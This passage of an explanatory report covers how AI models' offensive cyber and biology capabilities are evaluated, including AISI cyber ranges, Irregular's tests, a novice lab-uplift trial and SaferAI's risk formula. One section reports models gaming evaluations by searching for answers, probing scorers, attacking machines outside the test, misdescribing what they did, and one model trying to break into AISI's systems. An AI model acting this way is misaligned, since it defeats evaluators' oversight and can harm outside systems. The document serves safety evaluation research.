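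OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% later that month. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives a slightly lower figure for Mythos Preview, 68.6%, and puts the earlier GPT-5.4 at 52.4%. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is within the margin of error.

A real attacker has to combine many such skills in the right order. *CyScenarioBench*, from the security company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), observes that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. But if a model can't combine its skills, testing each skill separately would overestimate what it can do.

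The two kinds of test can also rank models differently. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on single challenges. On the ranges, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released three months before Opus 4.6.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts inside the network without login details and has to reach a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), researchers group the steps into nine milestones to measure partial progress.

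Each run had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At that limit, a run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The table gives the number of complete attacks on each range.

| Model | Date of results | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
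| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | No result given |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports the April figures for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* raised the GPT-5.5 figure to 3 of 10 and gave the results for the newer version of Mythos Preview. A model's abilities can therefore change noticeably without a new product name.

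The Beijing company Moonshot AI developed Kimi K3 and later released its weights. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the most recent leading models, but it completed The Last Ones once, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

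Ten runs are too few to rank models with similar results. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 runs, and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. Mythos Preview's improvement on The Last Ones could therefore be partly luck, although its first successes on Cooling Tower also suggest that it improved.

The results also depend on how many tokens the model can use. Mythos Preview kept completing more steps as it used more tokens, up to the limit, and AISI expects a higher limit would have improved its results further.

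A model that fails a range may still have some of the skills the range requires. On Cooling Tower, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial equipment, so the test gave little evidence about whether it could attack that equipment.

### How reliable each step has to be

If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally difficult and independent, the product rule would show how reliable a model had to be at each one. Let *p* be the chance of passing a step. For a model that completes 3 runs in 10,

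*p*³² = 0.3, so *p* = 0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963

The model would pass each step about 96% of the time. To complete 6 runs in 10, it would have to pass each step about 98% of the time. Small gains at each step compound over a long attack, so cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% doubles the number of completed attacks.

Under the same assumptions, a model with a 73% chance of success at each step would complete about one attack in 24,000. Mythos Preview completed 3 in 10, so its score on expert challenges cannot be its success rate on a typical step. Many of the steps are probably easier than an expert challenge.

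The steps are not equally difficult, either. A model that always passed 31 steps and passed the last one 30% of the time would also complete 3 runs in 10. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18. If the steps were equally difficult and independent, failed runs would average about 12. Ten runs are too few to be sure, but the difference suggests that the hardest steps come later.

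GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell from this whether the next step required a skill the model lacked or the model had trouble sustaining a long plan. Evaluators could test this by starting the model at step 12 with everything it should have found by then.

The steps also depend on one another. Information from one machine can help a model get into the next, and a wrong assumption early on can mislead it for hours. All the steps share one token budget, so a model that needs many attempts at an early step has fewer tokens left for later ones and is less likely to complete them.

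### Zero Energy

The Last Ones is deliberately vulnerable, and its designers planted a route to the database, but AISI's next range, Zero Energy, has no planted route. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences.

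Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* lists some of those defences, including a dedicated workstation for administrators, protection of traffic inside the network and automated security software on its machines. The model had to take control of the research section without any hints from AISI.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026.

| Result on Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
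|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost per success | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. It succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which is unlikely to be due to chance even with so small a sample. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 74% to 100%.

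Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this on its earlier ranges. The network had no planted route, so the models could not have succeeded just by recognising a familiar puzzle.

GPT-5.6 Sol might also succeed with more time, more computing power or a different setup, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026). Its failures show that the Astra models performed better under the same conditions, but not that GPT-5.6 Sol is harmless.

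AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI warns that, at this rate, models may beat new ranges before developers finish building them.

### Irregular's tests on real software

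Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests. FrontierCyber uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench consists of multi-stage attacks, and the Atomic Challenges are narrower tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
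| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had predicted how difficult each challenge would be, but both models did better on the challenges it expected to be hard than on those it expected to be medium. Human predictions may therefore be a poor guide to which challenges are difficult for a model.

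GPT-6 Astra also found several previously unreported flaws, which Irregular is disclosing to the organisations responsible. One, in a widely used database system, would let an attacker with access to the server run commands on it. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. On an ordinary computer, an attacker would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox and complete the attack.

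Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets". Three months later, AISI reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network in every completed run. Both findings can be true because a network can have weaknesses in how its parts fit together even if each product is well protected. Zero Energy also lacked some protections that a real company could have.

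### What the simulated networks leave out

Some differences between Zero Energy and a real network make the attack easier, while others may make it harder. The table lists differences that AISI acknowledges, with the probable effect of each.

| Difference from a real attack | Probable effect on the model's chances |
|---|---|
| No security staff watch the network or respond | Raises them |
| The model starts with access to the network | Raises them |
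| AISI switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards | Raises them compared with the public version |
| Some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked the latest updates | Raises them |
| The network has no cloud services | Unclear |
| There are no old, neglected systems and no employees to deceive | Lowers them |
| No person guides the model | Lowers them |

A setup error also helped the models. Zero Energy's router was misconfigured, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines, though they still had no login details. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise". The next version will test models from both outside and inside the network.

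The error means Zero Energy did not test the whole pathway. The 23 successes show what the two Astra models can do after an attacker gains a foothold, but not how often the models could gain one.

The lack of human defenders could matter even more. The Last Ones has no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy has automated defences, but nobody investigates an alert or disconnects a machine. GPT-6 Astra's median attack lasted more than 42 hours, which would give a real security team plenty of time to notice it. Avoiding detection could therefore be the bottleneck, as it was for the group attacking the hospital.

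RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. Such tests would have to specify how good the defenders are, because a hospital with one part-time administrator and a bank with a security team on duty all night are very different targets.

Most organisations now use cloud services to manage logins and security, so a network without them is unusual. Zero Energy is also small and tidy, whereas a large company may have thousands of machines, some of them forgotten. NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

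AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker. A skilled team might have been able to break into the same network without the models, in which case they would mainly save it time and money. A model that can do nearly all the work for $168 could help a novice much more, if the novice could get around the safeguards on the public version.

### How cheating can inflate a score

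Cheating can also make a model appear more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. The term doesn't imply that the model intended to deceive anyone.

All five models AISI examined tried to cheat in some of their cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that each model had 475 runs.

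| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The models tried to cheat by searching the internet for answers, probing the scoring software and attacking machines outside the test. If every cheating attempt by GPT-5.4 had turned a failed run into a success, its score would have risen by 14 percentage points. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were less than 3 points apart on expert challenges, so a much smaller gain from cheating could reverse their order.

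The rates count attempts, successful or not, and AISI's automated monitor may have missed some. AISI also has people read the transcripts of the evaluations it publishes, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated those results. CAISI searched its past evaluations and found several cases of successful cheating, including some in which models found published answers to capture-the-flag challenges online.

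Asking a model about its actions is not a reliable check. When AISI asked models about their attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action.

Evaluators can prevent some cheating by cutting off internet access, as AISI did for Zero Energy, but this makes the test less realistic. For this reason, AISI left internet access on for a different set of 122 range runs with seven models.

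Cheating can show that a model has a dangerous ability. AISI once gave a model a challenge that was impossible to solve because of a setup error. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against weaker systems. A score of zero on the challenge would not have reflected this attempt, which was the most worrying thing the model did.

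### Whether ranges are a better guide to danger

Ranges are better than single challenges at showing whether a model can carry out an attack, because completing a range requires the model to combine its skills. A complete run of The Last Ones shows that a model can do this, at least against a small, weakly defended network, which a score of 52% or 69% on expert challenges does not show.

Whole-attack tests also separate the strongest models more clearly. GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 94% on Irregular's narrow network attacks, so GPT-6 Astra had little room to improve. On CyScenarioBench, Astra's success rate was more than twice Sol's. AISI's single challenges also leave little room for improvement. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest every time, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

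But a stronger model is not necessarily a more dangerous one. Researchers have checked prostate cancer grades against deaths, but nobody has shown that models that complete more range runs go on to cause more real attacks. A completed range is a surrogate endpoint, although closer to the harm than a solved challenge.

Success on a range is also more informative than failure, since a model that fails might succeed with a larger budget, with some human help, or against a different network. AISI treats comparisons on its ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons on its single challenges because it has so few ranges.

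Single challenges can also test a step that a range leaves out. Nobody monitors the network in Zero Energy, so completing it gives little indication of whether a model could avoid detection by a security team. On Irregular's evasion challenges, GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and each succeeded only about half the time.

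## What can be tested in biology, where the last steps cannot be run?

Evaluators can let a model attack a simulated network, but nobody can do the equivalent in biology. To follow a biological harm pathway to its end, evaluators would have to make a dangerous pathogen and expose people to it, so the test could cause the catastrophe. Having volunteers make the pathogen without exposing anyone to it would also be reckless, because it could escape and the volunteers would leave knowing how to make it.

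Evaluators therefore use stand-ins, such as exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks. These resemble the surrogate endpoints used in cancer research, but evaluators cannot check them against the real outcome because there is no record of AI-assisted biological attacks.

### How far each stand-in lies from the harm

| Stand-in | What a good result shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model knows the science | Someone has to ask the right questions and turn the answers into a plan |
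| Troubleshooting questions | The model can explain why an experiment failed | A novice has to notice the failure, describe it and fix it by hand |
| Written plans | A person using the model can produce a workable plan | The person has to obtain the materials and carry out the plan |
| Harmless laboratory tasks | A person using the model can do similar practical work | The person has to set up a laboratory, make something dangerous and use it |

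UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, has results for all four. On open-ended biology questions, people with PhDs scored 38%, and the best models scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. On troubleshooting questions, the experts scored 44%, and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%. In 2024, Righetti had cited troubleshooting questions as something models still did badly.

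For the written plans, AISI compared non-experts who used AI models with others who had only the internet. Graders marked each plan out of ten, and a mark below five meant that it lacked something essential. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, that odds ratio would give 54% in the other group, a success rate 2.7 times as high.

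AISI says less about its laboratory studies. It reports that novices could succeed at hard tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. That link is weak evidence of uplift, because determined people may both ask the model more questions and work harder.

Some written tests are still hard for models. For *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 149 changes that scientists had made to published laboratory procedures during real experiments, and asked nine models to work out suitable changes. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. The researchers work for Benchling, which sells software to laboratories.

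### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known stand-in is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and so measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

To get a question right, a person or model must pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten.

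The first three scores below come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer. The last score comes from *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times, May 2026).

| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% |
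| Expert virologists with the internet only | 22.2% |
| Novices with AI models, mainly from 2025 | 27.7% |
| The latest models alone, May 2026 | 55% to 61% |

Models had passed most experts a year earlier. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR.

The novices' scores come from only ten people without a scientific background, who answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI models. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so virologists might score higher than 22% with more time.

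Scores from different reports may not be comparable either. Hindustan Times says the VCT has 322 questions, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* says 279 and uses only the 107 that need no images.

Zhang and colleagues also ran seven other sets of computer-based tasks, some of them with 47 people who could program. Across all eight sets, access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

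The novices often did worse with the models than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. The synergy ratio proposed by Vaccaro and colleagues would be 0.51. Some novices may have overruled correct answers they could not judge.

AI made no clear difference in one set of tasks, where everyone received the scientific paper they needed. The internet group scored 58.2%, and the group with AI scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models help with such tasks mainly by finding the right source. Errors in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable, but it is an example of a capability that adds little once someone has the right document.

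### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Practical work with harmless materials is the closest stand-in for the harm. Earlier studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which Righetti helped to run. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. About half were studying or had studied a biological subject.

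The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before the random assignment.

Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory. The researchers gave them goals and a stock list that included materials they did not need, but no procedures. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

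The trial's preregistered main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |

AI had no statistically significant effect on the main outcome or on any single task, but there were some signs that it helped. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

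Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap on the cell-growing task was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5% (p = 0.025). But this comparison excludes people who dropped out, and they may have differed between the two groups.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. More of the AI group than of the internet group reached 21 of them. The internet group did better on the remaining step, the last one in the DNA task. The 21 results are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four.

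The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all three companies that supplied models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it.

### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so a little luck could have changed which group did better. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its completion rate would have been higher than the other group's, at 7.8% to 6.6%.

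The confidence interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, allows for this kind of luck. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, AI could have cut it to 1.6%, raised it to 17%, or had no effect. But Active Site says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence" that AI did not have a large effect. Vaccaro and colleagues used a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and the trial makes an increase that large unlikely for novices with mid-2025 models.

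The researchers had expected many more people to succeed. They planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Biologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) gave lower estimates, of 12% and 27%, but these were also too high.

At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

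Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The probability that AI helps at all was 85.5% under the model.

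They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered outcome. Its upper limit matches the one for the core tasks only by coincidence.

The estimate of 1.42 also applies to a single task, and gains can compound along a pathway. If AI made each of three successive tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would be 2.9 times as likely. The trial showed no sign of compounding, as the same statistical model estimated a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for the three core tasks together.

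### Wrong advice and missing hands-on skill

A novice can fail in the laboratory because the plan is wrong or because they cannot carry it out. Hong and colleagues had noticed that the models often recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task. The AI group made its first requests sooner than the internet group but was about as likely to ask for the right things. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

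In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It concentrated on choosing the materials and the method, the part of the DNA task that people could do entirely on a computer.

The trial's original count was based on which materials people requested, while the reanalysis counted what they used in their last attempt. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed, which suggested a severe shortage of hands-on skill. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those.

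| Stage of the DNA task | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also had the right method | Not counted separately | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 (21% of 56) | 12 (41% of 29) |

In the original count, 93% of people passed the planning stage and 21% of those succeeded in the laboratory, so nearly all the difficulty seemed to lie in the laboratory work. In the reanalysis, 48% passed the planning stage and 41% of those succeeded in the laboratory, so the two stages were about equally difficult. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of 20% in both cases.

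If everyone had started with a correct plan and the success rate had stayed at 41%, about 25 people would have finished instead of 12. This is probably optimistic, because people who plan well may also be more careful in the laboratory. These counts cover only the people who had AI, so they don't give a new estimate of uplift.

Rodriguez and colleagues then compared advice from mid-2025 models with advice from 2026 models. The newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had mattered most, and they handled badly worded questions much better. Novices are likely to word questions badly, so the second improvement could matter as much as the first.

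The researchers chose this part of the task because they expected AI to be useful there. Better advice may help less where people have to judge by eye whether an experiment is going well.

### Harmless, or measured too early?

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, some people took the trial as proof that novices lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice. On that view, a model's high VCT score is close to an indolent finding, because a novice cannot turn the model's answers into practical work. Others concluded that the models of 2025 were not yet good enough.

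Some of the evidence supports the first view. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used the models and whether they completed the cell-growing task, whereas AISI did find one in its laboratory studies. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

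Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak defence, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. This is expert opinion, based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The trial supports them on one point, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI, which the researchers had expected to be difficult for people who had never been shown how. But more than 90% of both groups failed to complete the core tasks, even with an equipped laboratory and eight weeks to practise.

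The trial looks more like an early measurement than proof that the capability is harmless. The models were skilled at answering troubleshooting questions but lacked a related ability that novices needed, choosing the right materials and method. Developers have since improved that ability. The trial also did not show that a lack of hands-on skill would still stop most novices who had the right advice, because fewer than half of those who started the DNA task ever tested a workable plan.

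Better advice on paper does not show that novices would succeed more often in the laboratory. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The newer models could raise novices' success rate considerably, or novices could receive correct plans and still fail to carry them out.

A repeat of the trial would still leave out parts of the pathway. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, as they would in Righetti's proposed trial, and they did the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next. This made their work easier than a real attacker's, but being unable to ask anyone for help or study at home made it harder.

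The trial also tested only novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists may benefit more from the same models, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. A small effect in novices therefore does not rule out a larger one for an attacker with a biology degree and some laboratory experience.

Forecasters expected the risk of harm to rise by less than the effect measured in the laboratory. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

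## Can capability scores be turned into a probability of harm?

The forecasters who estimated the risk of an outbreak used their judgement to turn a laboratory result into a probability of harm. A risk calculator would instead use a formula that other people could check. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has made one of the first attempts to build such a calculator, for cyberattacks.

Developers usually add safeguards once a model's abilities cross a threshold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) argues that this approach never measures the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

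### Attackers, attempts, success and damage

SaferAI's formula multiplies four numbers:

Expected damage per year = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues applied it to nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. They publish only one in full, ransomware against small companies with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are crews of about ten people who rent their ransomware from a larger criminal operation. They break in through a flaw in a public website or device, copy the victim's files, encrypt the originals and demand payment. The figures below assume that AI gives the attackers no real help.

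| Input | Best estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Crews that attack in this way | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per crew per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Product of nine steps, each with its own range |
| Ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

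Ten crews would make 2,000 attempts a year and succeed about 128 times. Each success would cause roughly $0.8 million in damage, for a total of $102 million a year. Of the nine steps, getting malicious code to run is the least likely to succeed, at 50%.

Few of these inputs come straight from data. To estimate the number of crews, the researchers assumed there were 700 affiliates, the criminals who rent ransomware. They assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person crews and that 40% of the crews attacked companies of this size. Of those, 40% both stole and encrypted data, and 29% of that group got in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten crews. With one crew instead of ten, the annual damage would be $10 million, and with 40 it would be $410 million.

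The number of attempts is even less certain. The researchers chose 200 after considering three figures: 150 from the amount of work ten people can do, 350 from past attacks, and 400 from how often a crew would need a success to stay motivated. The figure of 350 is based on an assumed three or four successful attacks per person per year. But most of the underlying records list successes per affiliate, and elsewhere in the same calculation an affiliate can be a whole crew. If the records are for crews, the figure should be about 35.

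The researchers also compared their result with real payments. Their inputs imply about $21 million a year in ransoms for the ten crews. Scaling that up to an assumed 3,000 people in the trade gives about $600 million, not far from the $813 million that the company Chainalysis counted for 2024. This suggests that the baseline is roughly the right size. But errors in the inputs could cancel out, as they did in PREDICT *Prostate*'s total deaths, and the comparison does not measure what AI adds.

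### How a benchmark score enters the formula

SaferAI would like a direct formula linking benchmark scores to risk, but it has no data to fit one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out SaferAI's full method, therefore uses expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting expert judgements that it borrows from the nuclear power industry.

The experts see a benchmark task and assume it is the hardest one the attackers' AI model can solve. They estimate each input again, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. After discussing one another's reasons, they make a second estimate. The tasks come from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them.

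A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each input from that expert's range and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a distribution of possible damage.

The ransomware scenario needed 50 estimates from each expert in each round, so the nine human experts did only that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different security specialists. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. The results are below, and each cell gives the most common value, followed by the 5th to 95th percentile.

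| Simulated experts' estimate | With the best AI models of late 2025 | With AI models that solve every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|
| Crews | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per crew per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Damage per year | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The $103 million and the earlier $102 million are different kinds of estimate, so their closeness doesn't mean that AI added almost nothing. The earlier figure is the product of best guesses, whereas the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. The width of the range matters more. For late-2025 models, the top is about 200 times the bottom.

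Human experts expected AI to increase the damage far more than simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as much. The two groups' probability estimates differed by an average of no more than 6%, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of crews, were up to 70% lower. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites another study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

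In two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage was lower with the AI models of late 2025 than without AI. The simulated experts reasoned that an unreliable tool could hinder a skilled attacker. However, part of the drop comes from the arithmetic, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline. For quantities, the method calculates an average as (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* is the lowest value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. If the most likely number of crews is 10 and the range is 1 to 40, the average is 13.5. If an expert narrows the range to 5–15, the average falls to 10, although the best guess hasn't changed.

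The formula also assumes that attackers have full use of the AI model and that defenders do not improve. Safeguards could be added as a fifth number, the chance that an attacker gets around them. A new kind of attack is harder to include because it has no baseline to multiply. Murray and colleagues advise against using their figures for decisions, and say the figures are mainly useful for showing experts exactly where they disagree with each other.

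### Why experts disagree

An earlier SaferAI pilot shows one such disagreement in detail. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), security experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create and deploy malware with an AI model's help, given an assumed 25% chance without AI. They considered five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty and discussed them in two separate groups. The table gives their estimates for the fourth task, which took the fastest human team about four hours.

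| Expert | Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | A | 40% | 55% |
| 4 | A | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | B | 35% | 33% |
| 7 | B | 32% | 33% |

Discussion narrowed the differences within each group but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 percentage points to 25. Over a pathway of three such steps, success would be about 13 times as likely with AI as without it based on group A's average, and 2.3 times as likely based on group B's.

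Both groups had the same information about the task but disagreed about what it would mean for a model to solve it. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that could do such difficult work would help them greatly. Group B replied that a challenge is a tidy, isolated problem, while real malware development involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Murray and colleagues conclude that more capture-the-flag challenges would not settle this disagreement. Comparing people who have the model with people who don't would be more useful.

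The pilot is weak evidence about the size of the risk. Seven experts finished it, and the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding the question. Each task took only 15 minutes, and some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate every time the tasks got harder.

### When the tests miss what a model can do

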